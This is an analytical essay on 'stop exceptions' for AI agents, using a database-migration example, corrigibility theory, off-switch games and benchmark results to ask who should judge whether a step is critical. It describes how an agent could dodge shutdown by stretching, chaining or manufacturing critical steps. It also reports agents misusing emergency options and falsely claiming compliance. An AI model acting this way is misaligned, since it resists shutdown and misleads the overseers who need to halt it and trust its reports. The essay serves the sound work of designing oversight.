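# Self-declared critical steps as a way for AI agents to avoid shutdown

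## What a stop exception is and how an agent could misuse it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the strict standard that operators must be able to pause, redirect, halt or undo an agent's work safely at any moment, by means the agent cannot tamper with. A stop exception is a rule that departs from this standard by letting an agent finish certain steps before it obeys an order to stop. The rule exists because interrupting those steps halfway does more harm than completing them or never starting them. If the agent judges which steps qualify, it also gains a way to keep running after being told to stop.

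Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database to a new server. It spends 40 minutes copying records. Anyone can stop it during this time without much harm, because the old database still works and the company can discard the partial copy. The agent then spends 90 seconds switching the company's applications to the new server one after another. Stopping it during those 90 seconds would leave some of the day's orders in one database and some in the other, so neither would be complete.

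The model inside the agent only writes text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it messages and carries out the actions specified in that text. A stop request is an order to stop work from someone entitled to give it, in this case the engineer on duty. A critical step is one that, if interrupted partway, leaves things worse than if the agent had finished it or never started it. The switchover is a critical step, but the copying is not. Suppose the stop request arrives 30 seconds into the switchover, and the agent answers that it is in a critical step and needs another minute. That answer is a criticality claim, and the stop exception is the rule under which the harness accepts the claim and waits.

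*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of 30 design decisions, treats everything the model writes as a request that the harness may refuse. One of its invariants is that no new tool run or model request starts after a stop. Joshi's own harness failed the checklist item on stopping, so even a plain stop takes some engineering. A stop exception suspends this invariant during a critical step. If the agent itself declares the step critical, its claim decides whether the invariant applies, instead of being a request that the harness may refuse.

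Still, there are decent reasons to want such a rule. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can usually stop safely with a button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", though Perez observes that such provisions rarely specify what a safe state is. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagined an agent that receives the shutdown signal after it has started constructing a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built could keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. They warned that a policy of disposing of dangerous materials before shutting down seems open to outcomes that follow its wording but defeat its purpose.

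### Stretching, chaining and manufacturing

Stretching means making a critical step last longer, or cover more, than it needs to. The agent might declare that the switchover has begun with ten minutes of copying left, and declare it finished only after a 20-minute check of the new server. It would then be protected for about half an hour when the switchover needed only 90 seconds. Because part of the claim is true, the rest is harder to question.

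Chaining means starting each critical step before the previous one ends, so that there is no point between them at which to stop. After the customer database, the agent switches over the billing records, then the mailing lists, with each switchover overlapping the last. Ten switchovers of 90 seconds each add up to 15 minutes without a stopping point, even though each claim to be in a critical step may be accurate.

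Manufacturing means creating a critical step that the task did not require. In minute 12 of the copying, the agent moves a first batch of customers to the new server early. For the remaining 28 minutes, live data sits on both servers and a stop really would do damage. The agent's claim is therefore true, but the agent created the danger itself. Moving customers in batches can also be good engineering, so the act alone does not show that the agent is misusing the exception.

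### Why an unfinished task is reason enough

An agent could do all this without wanting to survive. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues this using the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot rates outcomes by how much chess it gets to play, it will rate being switched off very low, because it could then play none, and it will act to prevent it. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. If the database agent at minute 12 ranks outcomes by whether the migration gets done, it too will rank stopping below carrying on.

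Soares and colleagues modelled the agent as maximising a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, and argued that almost any such function gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The agent earns its ordinary task score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that for any action that slightly lowers the agent's task score and makes a press less likely, the agent prefers that action if the score for shutting down is below a certain threshold.

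A false criticality claim can be that action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished migration is worth 10 to the agent, an obedient shutdown is worth 2, and a stop has a 50% chance of taking effect before the work is done. Without a claim, the agent's expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If a claim lowers the value of finishing by 0.5 and cuts the chance of an effective stop to 10%, the expected value with a claim is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.75. The agent does better by making the claim unless an obedient shutdown is worth at least about 8.9. Designers cannot simply set that value very high, because the paper also proves that an agent that gains enough from being shut down has a reason to provoke it.

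Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* extends the argument to agents that need not maximise a single score. It presents three theorems, paraphrased roughly here. The first is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed (and one that prefers a press will try to cause one). The second is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

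Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it can discover between zero and five facts, either in a short run that ends in shutdown or in a longer run, and prefers more facts to fewer within each. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. A patient agent, one that would rather find 101 facts later than 50 now, will, under mild assumptions, give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and find the 101. A database migration requires this kind of patience, because 40 minutes of copying achieves nothing until the switchover.

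These results apply only to agents whose preferences are orderly in stated ways, such as agents that can rank any two prospects or else count them as exactly equal. It is an open question how far present language-model agents fit that description. The results also depend on the agent's goal. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) discusses an agent whose goal is to be shut down, and such an agent would have no use for a delay. For ordinary tasks, the theory gives a reason to expect some pressure towards carrying on, and experiments on agents told to stop fit it so far. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that agents resisted because they were trying to finish the task, and it found no strong evidence of a survival drive.

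### Error, habit and pretext

An engineer who reads "critical step, please wait" at minute 12 cannot tell from the message why the agent sent it.

The agent may honestly be wrong about the step. It may think the copying is one indivisible operation, or that a partial copy corrupts the original. Current agents are poor at judging when to halt, even when nobody is pushing them to finish. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, includes points where a prerequisite has failed and the agent should stop. The researchers told the agents that a justified halt counted as completion and that invalid continuation would earn nothing, so eagerness to complete the task can't fully explain the results. At those points, 12 of 13 agents chose correctly less than half the time, and DeepSeek-v4-pro did so 23% of the time. Failed prerequisites are not critical steps, but these results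 make honest error about critical steps plausible, though they don't measure how common it is.

Training can also leave an agent with a habit of trying to finish its tasks. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent did not have permission to change. In 98.6% of those runs the agent gathered enough evidence to know it was stuck, but a third of the runs used up their whole budget. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards completion. That is a reasonable guess, but they compared already trained models and did not vary the training.

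*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on recorded runs of different lengths. On one simple task, a model trained on long runs succeeded in three of eight attempts and averaged 23.1 episodes per attempt. A model trained on runs half as long succeeded in five of eight and averaged 13.0. Eight attempts is a small sample, and the persistence learned from long runs helped on tasks that required recovering from errors, so developers have good reason to keep some of it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes an extreme form of this persistence, in which the agent treats a shutdown order as another obstacle to get past.

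Or the agent may internally represent the copying as safe to stop but claim that it isn't. Models have already shown some of the behavior this would require. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) first tested whether models could identify what a user meant by an ambiguous instruction. All but the smallest did so perfectly. Some of the strongest then exploited the ambiguity by giving away a single object however large their budget was, so misunderstanding the user cannot explain their behavior. The phrase "worse if interrupted" is similarly ambiguous.

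The three causes should produce different patterns over many runs, though this is inference. An agent making honest errors should sometimes protect harmless steps and sometimes stop in the middle of dangerous ones. An agent with a habit of finishing tasks should claim exceptions less often once the task is done. An agent using the exception as a pretext should claim it mostly when doing so delays shutdown. The agent's own explanation does little to show which cause is at work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons agents gave for carrying on, such as being "nearly finished", and warns that a stated reason does not establish the underlying motive.

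The remedies also differ. Better information about the steps corrects an error, and different training or clearer instructions may weaken a habit, but a pretext could persist despite all of these. A designer who cannot tell which of the three caused a false claim should plan for a pretext, because limits that work against a deliberate false claim will also work against a mistaken or habitual one. These limits do not help when an agent wrongly stops in the middle of a switchover.

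### Misuse under a rule the agent was given

If an agent refuses a stop request outright, it breaks a rule, and anyone who reads the log can see that. A stop exception allows the agent to finish a critical step first, so an agent that reports a critical step and finishes it may leave no visible violation. In a chain of genuine switchovers, each log entry would pass review on its own.

The closest evidence concerns a different kind of exception. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. Many of the tools had an emergency option, which an internal document reserved for conditions that the task did not meet. The researchers had another model classify 178 of the violations. In 63 of them the agent used an emergency option, and in 30% it justified its action by saying that the exception applied.

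One agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It noted that the option was for re-sending a payment the bank had returned, but used it anyway and reported that it had followed the documentation. In 60 of the 178 runs, the agent falsely reported that it had complied.

These shares can't be used to estimate how often an agent would abuse a stop exception, because nobody in that benchmark issued a stop request and the 178 runs come only from tasks on which the agent broke the rule when told to persist and kept it otherwise. Results also varied widely between models. When instructed to see the task through, GLM 5.3 broke rules in internal documents in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The average over all 12 models was 32.2% without such instructions and 43.6% with them. The pattern still applies to stop exceptions, in that an agent can read the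 condition for an exception and then use the exception even though the condition does not hold.

A self-declared stop exception is harder to police than those emergency options. Lee and colleagues could check each run against a written condition, but when an agent declares its own step critical, the condition is the agent's judgment. Reviewers can't check that judgment unless somebody gives them something independent to compare it with. Training only partly solves this problem. Thornley points out that developers who penalise an agent for blocking a shutdown button may teach it to avoid only the methods they penalised. Thornley lists misleading arguments against pressing the button among the methods that could remain, and a false claim that a step is critical is one such argument.

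A designer who wants to allow the 90 seconds without also allowing the 40 minutes must therefore answer three questions. Must something outside the agent judge whether a step is critical? Can limits keep stretching, chaining and manufacturing within a known bound, even if every claim is false? And can anyone detect a false claim while the agent is working?

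## Deciding whether a step needs protection from interruption

If a designer can make a step safe to interrupt, the step doesn't need a stop exception, and these three questions don't arise. So the first job is to find out what an abrupt stop would do at each moment of the task, and whether a simpler change would remove the harm. Engineers who build chemical plants and heavy machines were doing this long before AI agents existed, and much of their practice applies to agents too.

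### Stops that follow a prepared order

A running chemical process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting a plant's power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Plants instead use what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. Engineers work out the order and build it into several layers, starting with the operator's response to an alarm. Next, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state if a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment come last. People choose the thresholds and the order before the plant starts up, and the sensors only supply the measurements.

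People also decided beforehand who may start the shutdown sequence. US rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. After a refinery fire in 2012, California authorised every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge to order one. But a prepared sequence helps only if someone recognises when to use it. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff misread several alarms, and a chemical release killed four workers.

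The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes for the company's robots. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it keeps power until it has come to a controlled stop and then loses it. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. According to Schneider Electric's summary of the rules, the category a machine needs depends on its risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. A manual from the motor maker JVL restates the standard's rule for emergency stops, which must be category 0 or 1 and override every other function in every mode.

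The stop categories have rough equivalents for an agent. Killing the harness and revoking its passwords resembles category 0. Letting the harness run a prepared wind-down and then revoking the passwords resembles category 1. Pausing the agent with all its access intact resembles category 2, which the machinery standard does not accept for emergencies. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a stop exception for the database switchover permits more than a category 1 stop does. A category 1 stop keeps the power on so that the machine can stop, while the exception lets the agent carry on with the job. If backing out of a step is as safe as finishing it, the designer only needs to let the agent back out.

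Some stops allow work in progress to finish. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The regulator wrote this exception into the order, and anyone tracking a flight could tell whether the aircraft was airborne and when it had landed, without relying on the pilot's opinion.

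A system can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes could not hold the train alone, so it also relied on its air brakes. That night firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed, so nothing was left running to maintain the air pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A stopped agent can also leave things unfinished, such as tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

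### What laws and developers' rules require

Under the current wording of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act doesn't define a safe state, but it requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. A non-binding recital adds that a system should have built-in constraints it cannot override, and that the overseer should be able to decide if, when and how to intervene. A self-declared stop exception is hard to reconcile with this recital, because it lets the agent partly decide when the overseer can intervene.

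These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for systems under Annex I. An agent that moves a shop's customer database would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

Other rules give a designer even less guidance. Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance, from statutes to company policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a running system. None of the 40 specifies the order of steps in a stop. Perez found one rule that partly addresses what to preserve, a Chinese requirement that providers store the relevant records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat.

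One of the South Korean laws contains something close to a stop exception. Anyone who receives a government agency's request for an emergency shutdown must comply unless there is good cause not to. The recipient presumably decides first whether it has good cause, which is the same weakness a self-declared exception has. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was more careful because it would have required developers to consider in advance whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

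OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to act, on 29 October 2026. The change log lists explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a new section under which a model must actively support attempts to shut it down. Under the revised document, models should also control and communicate the side effects of their actions, though users can now override that principle. The two principles conflict in the middle of a switchover, because stopping at once supports the shutdown but leaves orders split between two databases. An engineer who wants the agent to act a particular way in that situation should specify it in the agent's instructions beforehand.

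An example in the Model Spec shows how such an instruction might work. Before booking a business trip, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. It must not exceed either, even to serve the user's interests, as Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports. By the same reasoning, an agent that had agreed on 90 seconds for a switchover could not extend them, even to benefit the company. But a model may not follow a written rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

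Anthropic's counterpart is a written constitution, which in thezvi's comparison emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. This probably leaves more to the model's judgment when it has to choose between stopping and finishing. Perez found that the separate safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying development or withholding a release, but not for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard comes closer to the practical problem by having developers describe a rollback plan and their support for turning features off, including how long each takes to reach every endpoint.

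Protecting a step from interruption also makes sense only if the system can otherwise be stopped. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody and nothing stopped the system. In 35 incidents involving agentic systems, a stop was possible in principle but absent, and 30 of those lacked the technical means to stop the system. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped.

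These figures suggest that a company should make sure its plain stop works before it writes exceptions to it. They do not give rates for software agents in general, because the database contains only reported incidents, 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots, and the classification of autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the coding.

### Making a step safe to interrupt

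The most direct way to find out when an interruption would do damage is to interrupt the migration deliberately in a test. An engineer can run it on a copy of the data, kill the harness at a random moment, and record the state of the data and how long the repair takes. After a few hundred repetitions, the engineer will know at which moments an interruption is dangerous.

Whether a step needs protection also depends on which part the engineer stops. Perez points out that halting the model does not halt instructions it has already issued, and that cutting off one tool may leave the agent's program free to try another. A switchover that survives a halt of the model may still fail if somebody cuts the power to the server.

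Once the engineer knows where the harm arises, several well-known techniques can reduce it. However, Perez, citing a 2025 survey of agent security, notes that many deployed agents lack transactional safeguards or any way to roll back their changes.

A checkpoint is a saved record of progress that lets work resume after an interruption. Suppose the agent copies the customer records in 240 batches of ten seconds each, and the new database stores each batch together with its number in one operation. After an interruption, whoever resumes the work looks up the last stored number and starts with the next batch, so at most ten seconds of copying is lost. Checkpoints suit long jobs whose half-finished state is harmless. They do not help with the switchover, because if only five of the company's nine applications have moved, orders still go to two places even when the record of progress is perfect.

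For the switchover, the engineer needs something closer to an all-or-nothing transaction. In a transaction, the database keeps a group of changes provisional, then makes them all take effect at a single moment called the commit. If anything fails before then, the database discards the whole group.

Nine applications cannot switch databases in a single transaction, but the engineer can get a similar effect by making all nine look up the current database's address in one shared entry. The switchover then has four parts: close the old database to new orders, copy the last few orders across, change the entry, and open the new database. An interruption before the entry changes leaves the company unable to take orders for a while. This is a nuisance, but each order still has only one authoritative record, and a person or a simple program can reopen the old database.

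Transactions that span several databases usually use two-phase commit, in which a coordinating program first has every database confirm that it is ready and then instructs them all to commit. Between those two messages, each database keeps the affected records locked. If the coordinator fails then, the records can stay locked until it recovers or a person steps in. An engineer who tries to remove a critical step by making the agent the coordinator therefore creates another one between the two messages.

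Rolling back a database transaction can't undo effects outside the database, such as a charge to a customer's card or a sent email. A compensating action, such as a refund or a correction email, offsets the effect afterwards. The engineer should write the compensating action before the agent takes the original one, and the harness should keep a list of compensating actions still due.

Compensation may not undo every effect of a step, because the customer may already have overdrawn an account. The agent should not carry out its own compensating actions after a stop request. If it does, cleaning up becomes another reason to keep running, which is the difficulty Soares and colleagues raised with their example of a half-constructed building.

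Often the most useful change is to hand the dangerous step to ordinary software. The agent prepares the switchover, and the harness starts a fixed script that performs it without the agent. A stop request can then halt the agent immediately while the script runs to its end.

A script is less flexible than an agent. If the sixth application fails to connect, an agent might find a way around the problem, but a script can only follow whatever fallback somebody wrote for it. Someone other than the agent must also review the script, because an agent that writes its own script could make it any length.

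The engineer can usually confine any remaining danger to a shorter time. The commit point is the moment after which the tool that caused an effect can no longer withdraw it. Suppose the 90 seconds consist of 50 seconds of checking connections, 30 seconds of copying the last orders, four seconds of changing the shared entry and confirming the change, and six seconds of writing a report. If a stop request arrives in the first 80 seconds, the harness can back out by reopening the old database. The last six seconds need no protection. Only the four seconds around the commit point need an exception, and it would be much harder for an agent to stretch four seconds unnoticed than 90.

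### Comparing the cost of finishing with the cost of cutting

Some steps stay dangerous to interrupt even after all this, often because they act on a physical object or on a system that belongs to somebody else. For these, the designer has to compare the cost of repairs after an interruption with the harm the agent would do if allowed to finish. That harm is the amount it does per second while running, multiplied by the number of seconds left.

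Suppose, with invented figures, that a step needs 60 more seconds and that interrupting it would cause damage costing $20,000 to repair. If the engineer ordered the stop because the agent was overloading a server, letting it run might cost $50 a second. Finishing the step would then cost $3,000, so the engineer should wait. If the engineer suspects that the agent is leaking customer data, the harm might be $1,000 a second. Finishing would then cost $60,000, so the engineer should interrupt the step and pay for the repair. The two choices cost the same at about $333 a second.

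| Reason for the stop | Seconds left | Harm per second | Cost of finishing | Cost of cutting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded server | 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 20,000 | Finish |
| Overloaded server | 600 | 50 | 30,000 | 20,000 | Cut |
| Suspected leak | 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | Cut |
| Suspected leak | 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | Finish |

The time left matters as much as the harm per second. If the agent reports that it needs 60 seconds but it needs 600, an engineer who trusts that estimate will wait when interrupting the step would have done less harm. A time limit that the agent cannot extend protects against that mistake.

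The suspicion of a leak does not have to be strong either. If there is a 30% chance that the agent is leaking data and causing 1,000 units of harm a second, and otherwise it causes only 50, the expected harm is 335 units a second, which is enough to justify interrupting it with 60 seconds left.

Finishing a step can sometimes cause harm. Suppose the engineer ordered the stop after discovering that anyone on the internet can read the new server. Completing the switchover would send every new order there, and having only a few seconds left would not make finishing any safer. The designer then has to add the damage from a successful switchover to the cost of finishing, and that damage could easily exceed 20,000.

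The comparison also assumes that stopping the agent would stop the step. If a script is performing the switchover, the engineer can cut off the agent's network access at once and let the script finish. In the leak example, the company would then avoid nearly all of the 60,000 and all of the 20,000, as long as the data was leaking through the agent and the script was sound. This is the best argument for handing critical steps to ordinary software, even where that takes extra work.

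When the agent has to perform the step itself, the right response to a stop request depends partly on why someone made it. The agent may be able to estimate the time left and how hard an interruption would be to repair, but it may not know the reason for the request. An engineer who suspects a leak, for example, has good cause to keep that suspicion from the agent. The agent could therefore describe its step honestly and accurately and still be wrong to finish it.

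## Deciding who judges that a step is critical

The engineer knows the reason for a stop request and the agent knows how far the work has got, so whichever of them decides whether to wait lacks information the other has. Game theorists have studied simplified forms of this problem since 2016, and some of their results favour letting the agent decide.

### The case for the agent's own judgment

By the time of the switchover, the agent has issued every command in the migration and read every reply. It can tell at once whether the last orders have reached the new database, while an engineer who has just woken up might need several minutes to find out. The agent may also notice a danger that a rule written a month earlier would not cover, such as a payment provider that blocks the company's account after a dropped connection.

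The standard argument for deferring to a person comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the plan or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure how good its plan is.

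As a made-up example, suppose the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for a human who always allows a good plan and blocks a bad one is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out good or bad.

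This result depends on the human choosing well. In their counterexample, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. In the invented example, waiting beats acting only if the human chooses wrongly less than a third of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how sure a robot should be of what the human wants. A robot that is very sure, and knows the human to be irrational, has less reason to allow a shutdown, while one that is very unsure defers so much that it is little use. A rational engineer may choose just as badly as an irrational one when ordering a stop without knowing that a switchover has begun.

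The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an agent should sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want exactly the same thing.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files on a computer that runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The agent obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which it has. The agent can run the code, ask the human whether to run it, or drop it. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

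| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails safely) | +5 |

Suppose first that the agent always asks but can't tell the human which code it has, so the human has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The four combinations are equally likely, so the average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

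Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code brings +3 or −1. For modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0, which brings 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which brings +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. Part of the gain arises because the question lets the human infer that the code is modern.

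Under Proposition 4.3 in the same paper, always asking is an optimal strategy for the agent if it has no relevant information beyond what the human has, and never asking is an optimal strategy if the human has none beyond what the agent has. The second result is the strongest theoretical support for a self-declared stop exception. It applies if the engineer on duty knows nothing useful about the migration that the agent doesn't. But an engineer who has just ordered a stop usually has a reason the agent doesn't know.

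One remedy is to let the agent explain itself. Garber and colleagues show that if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is again among the best strategies. In the File Deletion Game, the agent only has to report "legacy" or "modern" honestly and then wait. The human then runs the code only when it fits, which raises the average payoff to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2.

More limited communication can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding a single message to the agent's vocabulary changes its best strategy from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the human better information can also reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent's best strategy is always to ask. If the human sees the whole number, the agent does better by running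 one of the two types of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. So a designer who gives the agent four status codes to send, or the engineer a better dashboard, can't assume that the agent will defer more.

### How far the game fits a stop in mid-step

In these games, the agent decides before it starts, it loses nothing by asking, and play ends after one action. None of these conditions holds when a stop request arrives in the middle of a switchover.

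The engineer has already decided to stop the agent by the time it has to respond. In the original off-switch game, a rational human pressing the switch is evidence that the plan is bad. An agent that shares the engineer's goals should therefore treat a stop request as evidence against finishing, unless it thinks the engineer didn't know about the switchover. The harness can largely remove that doubt by displaying "switchover in progress, about four seconds left" next to the stop button, so that an engineer who still presses it has taken the switchover into account.

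Asking also takes time, and waiting for an answer may interrupt the step. No person could answer within the four seconds around the commit point. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that they attach no penalty to human feedback and that earlier results need this assumption. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the agent's payoff for each question and for the human's oversight, so a question is worthwhile only if the answer improves the outcome by more than the penalty.

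The File Deletion Game can represent the damage from an interruption, because the value of switching off can vary with the state of the system and can be negative. But the agent makes only a single move, so it can't prolong a critical step, chain it to another or create one. The game therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that the agent's knowledge can be worth using at one particular moment. It doesn't model what happens when an agent can create such moments.

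### When the agent gains from running

The results so far also assume that the agent and the human want the same thing. Suppose the agent gets a private bonus, b, on top of the human's payoff whenever the code runs. This bonus is not part of the paper's File Deletion Game. It could represent a trained habit of finishing tasks or an agent's inflated view of its own usefulness. The agent need not be selfish to have such a motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that it is enough for the agent to believe it can do more good by staying on.

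The agent runs legacy code without asking, as before. With modern code, running it without asking is worth (−5 + 5) / 2 + b = b to the agent, and asking is worth (5 + b) / 2, because the human agrees half the time. If b is greater than 5, running it without asking is better, so the agent runs all code without asking and the human's average falls to (3 − 5 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 0.5. The human loses nothing when b is less than 5, because the agent then behaves exactly like one with no bonus.

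A designer usually won't know how large the bonus is. The safe alternative is a harness that makes the agent always ask, which gives the human a payoff of 1 whatever the agent wants. If p is the chance that the agent's bonus exceeds 5, giving the agent discretion is worth 1.75 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p to the human. Discretion is therefore better than always asking only if p is below 60%.

A limit of 60% would leave plenty of room for discretion, but it assumes that a crash loses the human only 5. If a crash loses 50, always asking is still worth 1, and giving discretion to an agent with no bonus is still worth 1.75. But an agent that runs everything now brings the human (3 − 50 − 1 + 5) / 4 = −10.75, so discretion is better than always asking only if the chance of such an agent is below 6%. For any crash loss above 3, the limit is 3 divided by that loss.

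| Cost of a crash | Bonus above which the agent never asks | Human's average from such an agent | Discretion pays if the chance of such an agent is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 50 | 50 | −10.75 | 6% |
| 500 | 500 | −123.25 | 0.6% |

The bonus needed rises with the harm a crash would do, so fewer agents may have one that large. That weakens the result, but designers have no way to measure the bonus in a trained model. The percentages come from a toy game and are not estimates for any real migration. In this game, discretion can gain the human at most 0.75, however harmful a crash is, while the possible loss keeps growing as the harm grows. That pattern should carry over, so the case for relying on the agent's judgment is weakest for the steps where a mistake would do the most harm.

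Making the agent wait but letting it explain works well in the File Deletion Game, even with an enormous bonus. If the human believes the report, the code runs half the time whether the agent reports "legacy" or "modern". Lying doesn't make the code more likely to run and only worsens the outcome, so the agent does best to tell the truth, and the human's payoff is 2. With a stop exception, the agent can gain by lying, because reporting "critical" always brings more running time than reporting "not critical".

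Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages whose sending does not itself affect the sender's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects both. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, they also found that the reports are more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more similar.

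An invented example shows how much information can be lost when the agent wants extra time. Suppose a step could need anything from 0 to 100 more seconds, all equally likely. The engineer wants to grant exactly the time needed, and the agent wants 10 seconds more than that. Each side considers a grant above its preferred amount as bad as one equally far below it. If the engineer believed exact figures, the agent would add 10 to each of them. The engineer can rely on only two answers, "under 30 seconds" and "over 30 seconds", and grants the midpoints, 15 and 65. An agent that needs exactly 30 seconds would like 40, which is 25 away from either grant, so it has no reason to prefer one answer. An agent that needs less prefers the short grant, and one that needs more prefers the long one. If the agent wants 25 extra seconds or more, the engineer can't rely on even these two answers and should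 grant 50 seconds whatever the agent reports.

Language models may be more honest than the senders in this theory, and they make mistakes that the theory leaves out. Still, the theory suggests that the harness should check claims that would lengthen an agent's run but can act on a report like "you can stop me now" without a check. An agent that makes such a report gives up running time, so a wish to keep running can't explain it, though the report could still be an honest mistake.

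### Five possible judges

A designer can choose among at least five judges, or combine them. The speeds below are rough.

| Judge | Information | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | Progress and purpose of the step, but rarely the reason for the stop | Immediate | May gain from a false claim that nobody can check |
| A list fixed beforehand | What the designer understood when writing it | Immediate | Misses unforeseen steps and can't show whether a listed step is under way |
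| A measured state of the system | The actual condition of the system, wherever somebody measures it | Milliseconds | Misses dangers that nobody thought to measure |
| A separate model | Logs and measurements, including those of unfamiliar steps | Seconds | Can err, and the agent's own text can mislead it |
| A human | The reason for the stop and what the company can tolerate | Minutes | Slow, and less careful when requests are frequent |

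A fixed list removes most of the agent's discretion. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, takes a similar approach to human review. The application's specification names the actions that need review, and the surrounding software enforces the checkpoint. The agent can also request a review if it is uncertain, but a coordinating program decides whether to involve a person.

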